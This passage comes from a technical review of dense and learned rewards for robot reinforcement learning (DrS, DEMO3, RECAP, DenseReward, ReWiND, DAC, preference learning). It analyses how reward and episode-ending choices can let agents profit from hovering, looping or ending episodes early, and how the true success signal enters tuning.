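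Kinose and Taniguchi sometimes found lower final scores with more demonstrations, and suspect that a flawed demonstrator holds the agent back late in training. They suggest reducing the imitation weight over time. *UniBYD* (2025) does this for robot hands that learn from human recordings. The imitation reward keeps its full weight while the success rate is low, and the sparse goal reward dominates later. The measured success rate determines when training relies less on imitation, as it does for the planner's demonstrations in Schuck and colleagues' work.

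## Learned progress rewards that keep the success signal

GAIL's discriminator is useful mainly to the agent it trains with. Once that agent behaves just like the demonstrator, the best discriminator gives every step the same reward, so a second agent trained on it would learn little. A discriminator that distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones avoids this problem, because successes and failures still differ however good the agent becomes. It needs a ground-truth label for every attempt, so its dense reward depends on the success signal from the start.

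### DrS: one discriminator for each stage

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) used this idea to learn dense rewards that can train agents on new tasks. A reward for approaching, grasping and moving an object could train a policy for either a two-finger or a three-finger gripper, whereas a policy for the two-finger gripper cannot control the three-finger one.

DrS divides a task into stages with short true-or-false tests called stage indicators. For opening a cabinet door, they check whether the gripper holds the handle, whether the door is open far enough and whether it has stopped moving. The stage number k starts at 0 and reaches 3 when the task is complete. Training repeats four steps:

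1. The agent attempts the task, and the software files each attempt under the highest stage it reached.
2. The discriminator for stage k, written D_k, learns to tell states in attempts that got past stage k from states in attempts that did not. Demonstrations are optional and count as successful attempts.
3. Each step earns R = k + α tanh(D_k(s′)), where s′ is the state that the step leads to and k is the stage of that state.
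4. An off-policy algorithm updates the policy to earn more of this reward.

The tanh function maps any number to the range from −1 to 1, and Mu and colleagues set α to 1/3. The reward per step is then between −1/3 and 1/3 in stage 0, between 2/3 and 4/3 in stage 1, and so on. These ranges do not overlap for any α below 1/2, so even a badly mistaken discriminator cannot make the reward in an earlier stage higher than in a later one.

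This guarantee applies to single steps but not to whole attempts. Suppose the plug task had one indicator for the plug's tip entering the opening and another for full insertion. An arm that leaves the plug half inserted could receive up to 4/3 on every step. If full insertion gave a reward of 2 once and ended the episode, the arm would receive more by never finishing. The reward favours completion only if the episode continues after success and the agent keeps receiving the top reward.

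### Reusing the reward on new objects

In the second phase of DrS, the discriminators stay fixed and new agents train from scratch on objects that were not used to learn the reward. The experiments used three task families from ManiSkill, a simulated benchmark.

| Task family | Objects used to learn the reward | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and move it to a point in the air | 74 | about 1,600 |
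| Turn a faucet | 10 | 50 |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 |

On all three task families, agents trained with DrS learned faster and reached higher success rates than agents rewarded only with the stage number. DrS performed about as well as the benchmark's hand-written dense reward on the first two families, but Mu and colleagues do not report that it did so on cabinet doors.

The reused reward still contains k, which the simulator computes from the ground-truth tests for every new object. Only the learned term, which lies between −1/3 and 1/3, transfers. DrS therefore replaces the hand-written guidance within each stage and keeps the true signal that marks the end of the stage.

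Access to a success test does not by itself produce a useful dense reward. VICE-RAQ, an earlier method in the comparison, trains a classifier to tell success states from all other states. Its agents failed even on the training objects, although it could query the true success test without limit. Mu and colleagues suspect that such a classifier rates nearly all early states as equally unlike success. DrS labels every state in a successful attempt as positive, so states where the agent is still approaching the object can also score high. ORIL learned its reward from a fixed set of recordings, and its agents also never succeeded. Without practice data to correct the reward, they could exploit its errors.

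In DrS, the number of stages mattered more than their exact definition. With the final success test unchanged, widening the tolerance for "object at the goal" from 2.5 cm to 5 or 10 cm made little difference to learning. With two stages instead of three, the reward still trained new agents, but more slowly. With only the final success test, DrS solved the training tasks, but its reward failed to train agents on new objects. Reusing the reward on this task family therefore required ground truth about intermediate progress as well as final success.

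To estimate how much human effort DrS saves, Mu and colleagues compare the reward code for the cabinet-door tasks. The hand-written reward has more than 100 lines, about ten terms and over 20 adjustable numbers, and took the benchmark's developers more than a month. DrS needs three indicators. The benchmark's existing success test supplies one, and the other two take seven hand-written lines with one adjustable number. This large saving comes from the one task family where DrS is not reported to match the hand-written reward. The estimate also leaves out the 100 to 200 demonstrations per family, which came from an agent already trained with reinforcement learning.

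### DEMO3: learning the reward during practice

*Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning* (López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) presents DEMO3, which learns the reward for one task while the agent practises it, whereas DrS learns a reward first and uses it on new tasks later. DEMO3 also trains a world model, a network that predicts how the scene and the reward will change after an action. The agent uses this model to compare possible plans before it moves.

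The reward has almost the same form as in DrS:

r̂ = r + β tanh(D_r(z))

Here r is the stage number from the simulator, z is the world model's summary of the camera images and joint positions, and β is 1/3. However, DEMO3 labels its training data differently from DrS. Suppose a robot grasps a cube, drops it and never picks it up again. DrS treats every state in that attempt as a positive example for stage 0, including the states after the drop. DEMO3 labels each state by the highest stage reached from then on, so the states after the drop become negative examples.

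The policy first learns to copy the demonstrations, and regular test runs in the simulator determine which saved version to keep. The agent then practises, following the imitation policy often at first and relying more on its own planning later. Half of each training batch initially comes from demonstrations.

López Escoriza and colleagues tested DEMO3 on 16 simulated tasks, using 5 to 100 demonstrations per task. The table gives average final success rates. DEMO3 builds on TD-MPC2, a world-model method that uses no demonstrations. MoDem adds demonstrations to a world model, and LaNE rewards the agent for reaching states near the demonstrations.

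| Tasks | Stages | DEMO3 | MoDem | LaNE | TD-MPC2 | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, robot arm (5) | 3 | 76.4% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Meta-World (5) | 2 | 78.0% | 71.4% | 7.7% | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| ManiSkill, humanoid (2) | 3 | 92.0% | 41.7% | 3.5% | 16.7% | 24.0% |
| Robosuite (4) | 1 | 87.5% | 25.3% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 31.0% |

The learned reward explains only part of this lead. When the team removed it on the ManiSkill arm tasks, pre-training and frequent replay of demonstrations still improved results considerably over TD-MPC2. The learned reward mattered most on long tasks with few demonstrations. With five demonstrations, only the full method made meaningful progress at stacking a cube and inserting a peg.

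Another experiment on those two tasks varied how much information the simulator provided. Learning was fastest with a hand-written dense reward, but it was nearly as fast with the learned reward and two stages. An engineer might therefore write one intermediate test, such as whether the peg is in the gripper, and use the discriminator to supply the rest of the reward.

DEMO3 still used hand-written dense rewards indirectly, because all its demonstrations came from a TD-MPC2 agent trained on such rewards with exact information about the scene. People could record demonstrations instead, but López Escoriza and colleagues did not test this or run the method on a real robot.

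### One label per attempt on a real robot

Stage tests are harder to write for a physical robot that folds laundry or makes coffee. At the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, relied on a single success label for each attempt. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The training method, RECAP, uses this reward:

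- 0 on the last step of a successful attempt
- −C on the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant
- −1 on every other step

A second network, the value function, learns to predict the sum of the remaining rewards from the images and the instruction. This sum is minus the number of steps left if the attempt will succeed, and a large negative number if it will fail. The predictions change throughout an attempt, so they turn a single label at the end into a dense signal.

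RECAP then calculates an advantage, which measures whether a stretch of movement went better than expected. In training on a specific task, it looks 50 steps ahead:

A = (sum of the next 50 rewards) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function estimates that 400 steps remain. If it estimates 330 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the prediction. If the robot fumbles and the new estimate is 420, the advantage is −70. The formula matches potential-based shaping with the value function as the potential, though RECAP does not sum these advantages as a reward.

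Instead, the software marks each action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and as negative otherwise. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive mark, so it favors the kind of action that preceded better outcomes. Bad attempts remain useful because the policy learns to associate them with the negative mark. Actions from human corrections always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts.

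The policy and value function first train on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and robots. For each target task, the policy then trains on demonstrations of that task, practises on the robot and trains again on the combined data. Amin and colleagues found that, on espresso making and folding varied laundry, the final policy achieved more than twice as many successful completions per hour as the version that had not yet learned from practice, and failed about half as often. Its success rate exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

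These gains do not all come from the outcome labels. In the cardboard box assembly task, each round of practice included 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human interventions. Completions per hour fell after the first round and were double the starting level after the second, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the interventions.

Two laundry experiments used no corrections. In one, four robots collected 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts in each of two rounds, and completions per hour rose by 50%. In the other, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up, and each attempt started from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot met this stricter standard 97% of the time. It received no new demonstrations, so it must have learned which folds to avoid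 from the labels.

How the policy learned from the labels also mattered. Amin and colleagues trained two other algorithms, including a version of PPO, on the same robot data for the T-shirts and shorts. Both struggled to improve on the policy from before practice. RECAP still depends on people to judge attempts, intervene and reset the scene, which the team lists as a limitation.

### DenseReward: a progress score with a limited total

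Some dense rewards come from a vision model, trained before the agent begins to practise, that estimates progress. The true success reward can then remain separate, and the engineer must decide how to weight the two. In simulation, *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight that prevents the progress scores from outweighing success.

The model receives the instruction, the current camera image and two earlier images. It outputs a progress score from 0 to 1 and a word for what is happening, such as "miss" or "collision". Training used 26,579 recorded episodes, of which 12,481 came from a simulation designed to produce failures. The software switched off collision avoidance to make the robot hit things and shifted the target of the grasp to make it miss objects. Other changes caused dropped objects, shaky movements and recoveries from collisions.

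In the simulated failures, the target score rises until the mistake and then falls. The simulator provides ground truth for these labels by detecting when the gripper touches the object, when the object leaves the table and when the arm nears the goal. Further checks discard episodes that did not turn out as intended, such as those where a shifted grasp still worked.

On held-out episodes, the model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.230 for the best other model tested. Without failures in the training data, the error rose to 0.131. These comparisons favour DenseReward because the test labels follow the same scheme as its training labels. DenseReward's error was 0.259 on recordings of real robots and 0.044 on those from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used in the reinforcement-learning experiment.

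### Why the weight depends on episode length

In LIBERO, the policy carries out actions in chunks of C = 5. The progress model scores the scene after each chunk, and the reward is

r = r_success + (C / T_max) × progress score

where T_max is the maximum number of steps in an episode. An episode contains at most T_max / C chunks, and each adds at most C / T_max, so the progress rewards cannot total more than 1. If success pays 1 and nothing is discounted, no failed attempt can earn more than a successful one.

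With a limit of 100 steps, the plug-inserting arm would complete at most 20 chunks, and each progress score would have a weight of 0.05. Hovering at a score of 0.9 would then earn a total of 20 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.9, while any insertion would earn at least 1. With raw progress scores and a success reward of 10, hovering earned 90 and insertion at most 35.

Even with the limit, a policy with a lower success rate can earn more reward. Suppose success ends the episode. One policy always inserts the plug by step 25 and earns at most 1.25. Another hovers until the last chunk and then succeeds half the time, earning about 1.9 on success and 0.9 on failure, or 1.4 on average. The second policy earns more because it collects progress rewards for longer. Potential-based shaping would preserve the ranking of policies by task reward.

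Discounting changes both results. With γ = 0.99, the reliable policy earns at least 0.79 and the hovering one about 0.75, so the better policy now earns more. But a success on step 100 earns only 0.37 before progress rewards are added, while hovering throughout earns about 0.56. A failed attempt can therefore earn more than a late success if the model gives the successful attempt low scores along the way.

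Fang and colleagues tested the combined reward with PPO, starting from π₀, an earlier vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. The model had already trained on LIBERO demonstrations. They evaluated each checkpoint in 500 trials. Adding the progress scores gave "competitive or improved" success rates compared with the success reward alone. This is modest evidence that the dense reward helps when the starting policy already succeeds in some attempts.

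### Two real-robot tasks with ten trials each

The real-robot experiments used a different reward. After each chunk, the robot received −1 plus the progress score, but if it completed the task, the reward for the final chunk was the progress score alone. Hovering at a progress score of 0.9 therefore gives a reward of −0.1 per chunk, while finishing ends the penalties and gives a final reward near 1.

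The limit from the simulation does not apply here. Suppose a slow but successful attempt takes 20 chunks and its score rises evenly from 0.05 to 1, so its rewards total −8.5. A failed attempt that climbs evenly to 0.9 in five chunks and hovers for another 15 earns −3.8. The reward still encourages a hovering robot to finish, but a quick approach that fails can earn more than a slow success.

Fang and colleagues left the weights of π₀ unchanged and used DSRL, which learns to choose the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. Training used only about 20 real attempts for stacking cups and 10 for putting a ball in a basket. They compared DSRL using its usual completion-based reward with DSRL with progress scores added.

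| Task | DSRL alone | DSRL with progress scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stack the cups | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Put the ball in the basket | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Success rose from 60% to 80% on one task and from 40% to 70% on the other. Both changes are in the expected direction, but ten trials per policy are too few to establish an improvement. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good policies would produce a gap at least this large about 63% of the time on the first task and 37% on the second. Both versions kept the completion signal, so the comparison tests only the value of adding progress scores to it.

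### ReWiND's success bonus

The abstract of *ReWiND* describes learning tasks "solely from language instructions" without new demonstrations. The full text shows that the robot also receives a ground-truth success signal during practice. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, define the reward for online training as

r = progress score + bonus × 1[success]

On the real robot, a human supervisor decides when the task is complete. That decision adds the bonus and ends the episode.

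The progress model learns from about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 training tasks, along with a large public collection of robot recordings. As in other video methods, a frame's target score is its position in the recording. To teach the model about failure, the software plays part of a successful recording backwards, so that a robot grasping a cup appears to drop it and the target score falls. The model also learns to give a score of 0 when the video does not match the instruction.

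The agent first trains on the demonstrations, with the bonus added to the last step of each. It then practises new tasks, such as closing a window after training on opening one. Zhang and colleagues considered detecting success by checking whether the progress score exceeded a threshold, but rejected this because the range of scores varied between unfamiliar tasks. A score that rises throughout an attempt can guide the robot, but if its final value differs between tasks, a fixed threshold may not show when a task is done. They had a person judge success instead, which added little work because that person already had to reset the scene after each attempt.

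The success signal also affects which data the real robot learns from. Half of each batch comes from the original demonstrations, a quarter from successful practice attempts and a quarter from failed ones. While successful attempts are rare, this split samples them more often than uniform sampling would.

In Meta-World, the bonus is 200 and episodes last at most 128 steps. Since the progress score is meant to stay between 0 and 1, a failed attempt can earn at most 128 without discounting, which is less than any success. On the real robot, the bonus is 125 and episodes last up to 250 steps, so a failed attempt can earn more than a success. Hovering at 0.9 for the whole episode would earn 225, while success on step 50 would earn at most 175. Discounting can remove the incentive to hover. With γ = 0.99, the value used for pre-training in simulation, hovering at 0.9 from a given moment is worth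 less than 90, while immediate success is worth at least 125.

Zhang and colleagues tested ReWiND on eight new Meta-World tasks. After 100,000 steps of practice, it reached 79% success, measured as the average of the middle half of the results. The best competing progress model reached about 40%. Agents trained with only the success bonus stayed near zero, worse than the pre-trained policy without any practice. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with ReWiND raised average success across five tasks from 12% to 68%, while the competing model raised it only from 8% to 10%.

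All the simulated methods received the same bonus of 200, so the differences between them reflect the quality of the dense reward. Agents given only the bonus scored near zero, so they needed more than a success signal to learn from so little practice. The experiments did not test ReWiND's progress score without the bonus and the success-based endings, so they do not show how much of the 79% depended on ground truth.

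## What the learner is told by when an episode ends

In ReWiND, the supervisor's verdict adds a bonus and also ends the episode. The ending can specify a task even without the bonus. Suppose the plug-inserting arm receives −1 on every step, whatever it does, and the episode ends only when the plug goes in. An insertion on step T then returns

G(T) = −(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this equals −100 + 100 × 0.99ᵀ. Success on step 10 gives a return of −9.6, success on step 25 gives −22.2, and never succeeding gives −100. The agent therefore maximises its return by inserting the plug as fast as possible, even though every reward is the same.

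With a discount of 0.99, a sparse reward of 99 for an insertion at step T and 0 elsewhere gives a return of 100 × 0.99ᵀ. This is always 100 more than the return from a reward of −1 per step until insertion, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. Ending the episode on success therefore gives the agent as much ground truth as rewarding success. If every episode ran for exactly 100 steps instead, all policies would return −63.4 under the per-step reward and the agent would have nothing to learn from.

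With a constant penalty at each step, the learner can gain by ending the episode early, even through failure. If a safety stop also ends the episode when the plug jams, jamming it on step 5 returns −4.9, which is better than any careful insertion. Schuck and colleagues remove this incentive for their four-legged robot by adding a large penalty for crashing.

Time limits need separate treatment because the task could have continued after the cut-off. *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for the widely used reinforcement-learning toolkit Gymnasium, distinguishes this case from reaching a terminal state. The critic's target should keep its future-value term at a cut-off. If the software drops that term, the last step before the limit gets a target of −1, the same as the step that completes the insertion.

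### Real robots trained on a constant

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this constant penalty in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* to train four real robots from camera images. An episode ended when the camera image passed a simple test. A wheeled robot finished when a green sticky note filled at least 20% of its view, and an arm finished when a bean bag covered more than 12%. All four robots learned from scratch within 60,000 to 160,000 steps.

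When a robot ran out of time, the software moved it to a new starting position without ending the episode and subtracted a penalty for the time the reset took. For example, with a reward of −1 per step and a penalty of 20 per reset, an episode with three time-outs of 100 steps each, followed by success after 25 more steps, would have an undiscounted return of −385.

Vasan and colleagues compared the constant penalty with a dense distance reward on a simulated two-joint arm that must reach a target. The dense reward led to faster learning, but the constant penalty led to better final policies, which reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one. On real arms, the advantage was marginal.

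The constant penalty does not solve the exploration problem. Vasan and colleagues chose time limits that produced about ten accidental successes in 20,000 random steps, which they treated as enough for learning. An untrained arm would insert a plug far less often.

### The zero after the last step

Learned rewards also affect whether an agent benefits from ending an episode, often without the designer intending it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traced this problem to the critic's target for the final step, which contains only that step's reward. This amounts to assuming that all later rewards are 0. Whether that makes ending the episode attractive depends on the rewards the agent would have received by continuing.

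GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent in effect receives a bonus for surviving. Another common reward, log D, is never positive, so it acts as a time penalty and encourages the agent to end the episode in any way it can. A third version, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign. But the discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained agent from the expert, so this reward is mostly negative early in training, and agents often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

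Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the survival bonus with a three-state example. The agent starts in state 1 and can move to state 2. From there it can go back to state 1 or on to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert reaches the goal in two moves, while a second agent goes back to state 1 once and takes four.

The move from state 1 to state 2 makes up half of the steps on both routes, so the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for it. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the looping agent's, which gives 2/3. The move back never appears in the demonstrations and earns about 0. With base-10 logarithms, as in the paper, the rewards are 0.3 for the first move and 0.477 for the move to the goal. At γ = 0.99 the returns are:

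- **Expert:** 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77
- **One loop:** 0.3 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.3 + 0.99³ × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

Natural logarithms give 1.78 and 2.44, with the same ranking. For the expert's route to win, the first move would have to earn less than

(1 − γ²)/γ × 0.477 ≈ 0.01

or, with the rewards unchanged, γ would have to be below about 0.73.

Retraining the discriminator does not remove the incentive to loop in this example. However often the agent loops, half of its steps are still moves from state 1 to state 2, and each still earns 0.3. After 100 loops, moving to the goal would earn about 2, but looping forever would be worth about 15.

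### A learned reward for having finished

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) replaces the implicit zero with a learned reward. Whenever an episode reaches a terminal state, in the demonstrations or in practice, the software adds a step in an absorbing state, an artificial state that leads only to itself. One extra input marks this state, and all its other inputs are 0. The discriminator scores the added step like any other, so the return from the final real step T becomes

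R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a) + γ²r(s_a) + …

where s_a is the absorbing state. The critic learns this sum through ordinary updates. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried writing it in closed form, as γr(s_a)/(1 − γ), but found training much less stable.

In the three-state example, with one absorbing step added to each episode, the best discriminator gives the absorbing state a reward of about 0.43 per step. The expert's route then has a return of about 42.4, and the loop has a return of about 41.9. Nearly all of both returns comes from the absorbing state, which the expert reaches two steps sooner.

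DAC also trains its policy and discriminator from a replay buffer, which reduced the practice needed by a factor of about ten on average. In two simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another. DAC learned both tasks quickly, while an agent with the always-positive reward and no absorbing state failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

### Scores without an expert

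Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how much an agent could learn from episode endings without any demonstrations. They replaced the trained discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. This was better than behaviour cloning, which used demonstrations. The agent earned more reward the longer it stayed upright, which is much of the task.

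*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests that isolate this effect. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until a ten-step limit, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in the first test and −1 in the second, so the best behaviour is to keep the first episode going and end the second early. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first test and did worse than random in the second. A third implementation did the reverse. All three had demonstrations from an optimal expert. Comparing them on only one test would have made a bias towards continuing or ending episodes look like skill.

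The same effect appears in ordinary benchmarks. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang (2021) trained GAIL with different reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. In the table, a score near 1 roughly matches the expert's.

| Task | Can end early | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
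| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The choice of reward formula made little difference when episodes had a fixed length. When a fall could end the episode, only the always-positive reward worked reliably. Wang concludes that this reward suits typical control tasks, but in these tasks its survival bonus happens to match the goal.

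### When an episode can end in several ways

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) found nearly the opposite in small grid worlds where the agent has to complete a task. In two of the five, only success ends the episode. In the other three, the agent can also end it by opening the wrong door, opening doors in the wrong order or touching lava. The table gives success rates over 60 attempts.

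| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | Choose the red door | Red door, then blue | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log 0.5, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

A constant penalty was enough for the agent to solve the empty room without demonstrations, as the derivation predicts. With four doors to choose from, the agent went to the nearest one under the same penalty, even when it was red.

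DAC did worst on the task with four doors. It uses the same absorbing state for every ending, so the high value it learns for finishing also rewards opening the wrong door. The discriminator can penalise only the steps that led to that ending. Jena and colleagues used their own on-policy version of DAC, which could explain some of the poor result.

They call log D − log(1 − D) "neutral" and argue that it removes both biases. If the discriminator were perfect, each loop would contain a penalised step as well as a rewarded one, so the agent could not gain by looping. With an always-positive reward and the same perfect discriminator, the agent gains by looping whenever γ is at least 0.618. But in Wang's results, the neutral reward scored about zero on three walking tasks, probably because an imperfect agent receives mostly negative rewards at first and can avoid more of them by falling, which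 ends the episode. No formula was best on every task, so choosing one already relies on knowing what the end of an episode means in that task.

DAC's absorbing state reduces the need for that choice, but the learner can still tell when episodes end. According to the documentation for imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, correcting the bias only lets different algorithms exploit this leaked information equally. In CartPole, where the episode ends when a pole falls, and MountainCar, where it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, a reward model only has to learn whether the reward is positive or negative. The library therefore raises an error by default if someone trains GAIL or a preference-based method on episodes of varying length. Its developers accept exceptions if the ending condition is trivial, the task is hard and the researchers disclose the condition.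 One example is a robot that solves a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over.

### Learning from preferences with the endings removed

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, removed this information from their experiments. Their agent never observes the task's reward. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent practises and updates its policy to earn more of a learned reward r̂.
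2. The software selects pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks which is better, or that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
3. Training adjusts r̂ to predict these choices.

The model assumes that a person is more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total reward:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / [exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)]

Here Σr̂₁ and Σr̂₂ are the sums of the learned reward over the two clips. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the person's choices. The full method averages several reward networks, assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, and has the person compare the pairs on which the networks' predictions differ most.

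With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched learning from the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The team had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them only at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless volleys.

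Christiano and colleagues found that termination conditions "encode information about the task" even when the agent cannot observe the reward. For the simulated robots, they replaced endings such as a fall with a penalty for leaving the permitted range. The agent did not receive this penalty directly but had to learn it from the comparisons. The Atari software still restarted finished games but did not signal the end of a game or the loss of a life, so the agent experienced one continuous episode. They also blacked out the score on the screen.

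In some experiments, a program generated synthetic comparisons from the true reward. Except in Pong, the program added a penalty in place of the game's ending. The learner still received ground truth through the labels, but no longer through the length of an episode.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

Preference learning has a weakness when episode lengths vary, because comparisons between equally long clips cannot determine a constant added to every reward. The constant changes both clips' totals by the same amount, so it does not affect any predicted preference.

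Suppose the learned reward for the plug task correctly gives 10 for an insertion and 0 otherwise. A reward with 0.2 added to every step would fit the comparisons equally well. Without discounting, a 25-step insertion would then earn 15, while hovering for 100 steps would earn 20.

In DERAIL's two tests, every step had the same true reward, so clips of equal length always tied and comparing them gave the preference learner no information. Its reward network kept its random starting values, and results across 15 runs ranged from random to expert level. The implementation also ignored whether a clip ended the episode.

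Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, tested a partial remedy in which clips continue past the end of an episode into an absorbing state whose reward is 0. A clip that finishes early can then be compared with one that keeps going, and such comparisons provide some information about the constant. In 30 random grid worlds, policies trained on the learned reward did significantly better with these extended clips, except with the smallest dataset, which had 300 comparisons.

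The remedy only partly removed the bias. In undiscounted tasks, the best policy never finishes if any loop has a positive total under the learned reward, and always finishes if every loop has a negative total. Knox and colleagues tested this prediction by using each learned function both as a reward for further training and as a direct score for choosing actions, where the constant is irrelevant. The two uses gave different results in 75 of 1,080 runs. They report that in 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which use did better.

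### Endings in current robot benchmarks

Simulator code often links success to the end of an episode. In BEHAVIOR's *termination condition base*, part of a simulator for household robots, every termination condition has one flag for whether it has triggered and another for whether it counts as success.

DenseReward's simulated experiments use the LIBERO benchmark. Each of LIBERO's 130 tasks has a scripted success check, according to the documentation of RoboVerse, a platform that reproduces the tasks. LIBERO runs on robosuite, which limits episodes to 1,000 steps by default and has a separate setting for ignoring the end of an episode. Training software can use a success check to end the episode, to give a reward or only to record the result, so the choice of benchmark alone does not show what the learner received.

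RLinf's *RL with LIBERO Benchmarks* reports that reinforcement learning has raised success on LIBERO to about 98–99%. RLinf's *LIBERO Evaluation* uses the measure "success_once", which suggests that one moment of success is enough. If training episodes stop at that moment, the policy never practises keeping the task completed, and this measure would not show whether it can.

Recent learned-reward systems also give the agent incentives to prolong or end an episode. ReWiND's progress score is positive, so the agent loses potential reward when an episode ends early. DenseReward's penalty of −1 per chunk on the real robot would favour finishing even if the progress score never changed. ReWiND's experiments did not control for the effect of episode endings by training on the progress score alone in episodes of fixed length.

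## Using the true reward to choose settings, checkpoints and reward code

Suppose a laboratory trains the plug-inserting arm only on a learned progress score, in episodes of fixed length. Ground truth still affects the result if the laboratory decides which policy to keep by counting true insertions.

Suppose a laboratory trains 20 policies with different settings to insert a plug, and tests each in 20 attempts. Ten of them have a true success rate of 80%. The other ten mostly hover and have a true success rate of 20%. If both kinds get similar progress scores, a laboratory without a success check can only pick at random, and its policy will succeed 50% of the time on average. A laboratory with the check can keep the policy that made the most insertions, which is almost certainly one of the good ten. That policy's true success rate is still 80%, but its test score will average about 93% because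 it is the highest of ten noisy scores.

Selection has added 30 points of real ability and 13 points of luck. Retesting the chosen policy on fresh attempts would remove the luck. The 30 points would remain, because the success check supplied information that the learned reward lacked. Even if all 20 policies had a true success rate of 50%, luck alone would raise the best test score to about 71% on average.

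### Tuning imitation on a reward it is not supposed to have

Imitation learning is meant for tasks without a known reward. Yet Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, report that most of the literature assumes access to the true reward when choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, though they do not count papers. They object that anyone who had this reward could train on it directly, so a user who has only demonstrations may not be able to match the published scores.

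To measure the effect, they trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks. Five involved walking or running, and four came from Adroit, a set of tasks for a robot hand. The three algorithms were behaviour cloning, a discriminator method similar to DAC, and PWIL, which rewards the agent for staying close to the demonstrated states and actions. They then simulated 100 practitioners for each algorithm and task. Each practitioner tried 25 configurations, kept the best one according to some substitute for the true reward, and was scored by the resulting agent's true return.

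| Substitute | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State divergence | Distance between the states the agent visits and the demonstrated ones | Best for all three algorithms |
| Action error | Difference between the agent's and the expert's actions in demonstrated states | Worse, but at least 75% of the expert's score in some cases |
| Random network distillation | How unfamiliar the agent's states are to a network trained on the demonstrations | Good for walking, weaker for the robot hand |
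| Imitation return | Total learned reward | Usually worse than action error |

The learned reward was thus a poor way to choose between agents trained on it. A discriminator's reward changes throughout training, so totals from different runs may not be comparable.

When state divergence determined both the algorithm and its settings, average returns stayed close to the demonstrator's on both groups of tasks. On the robot-hand tasks, however, each algorithm did much better when the true return determined its settings. Some policies outscored the expert they were copying, which Hussenot and colleagues attribute to the selection process.

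Reusing settings from another task with a known reward was less reliable. On a scale where 1 is the demonstrator's return, the discriminator method scored 1.10 on the humanoid task with settings chosen using that task's own reward. With settings from any one of the other eight tasks, it scored between 0.06 and 0.31. Behaviour cloning was less sensitive to the change, falling from 0.65 to between 0.25 and 0.50.

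State divergence may be harder to use on a real robot. The experiments computed it from exact simulator states and good demonstrations, whereas camera images would first need a representation in which distances are meaningful. Tuning on the true reward also still occurs. *SynIL* (2026), a method for learning from imperfect demonstrations, sets one parameter to the value that gave the highest correlation with the true reward.

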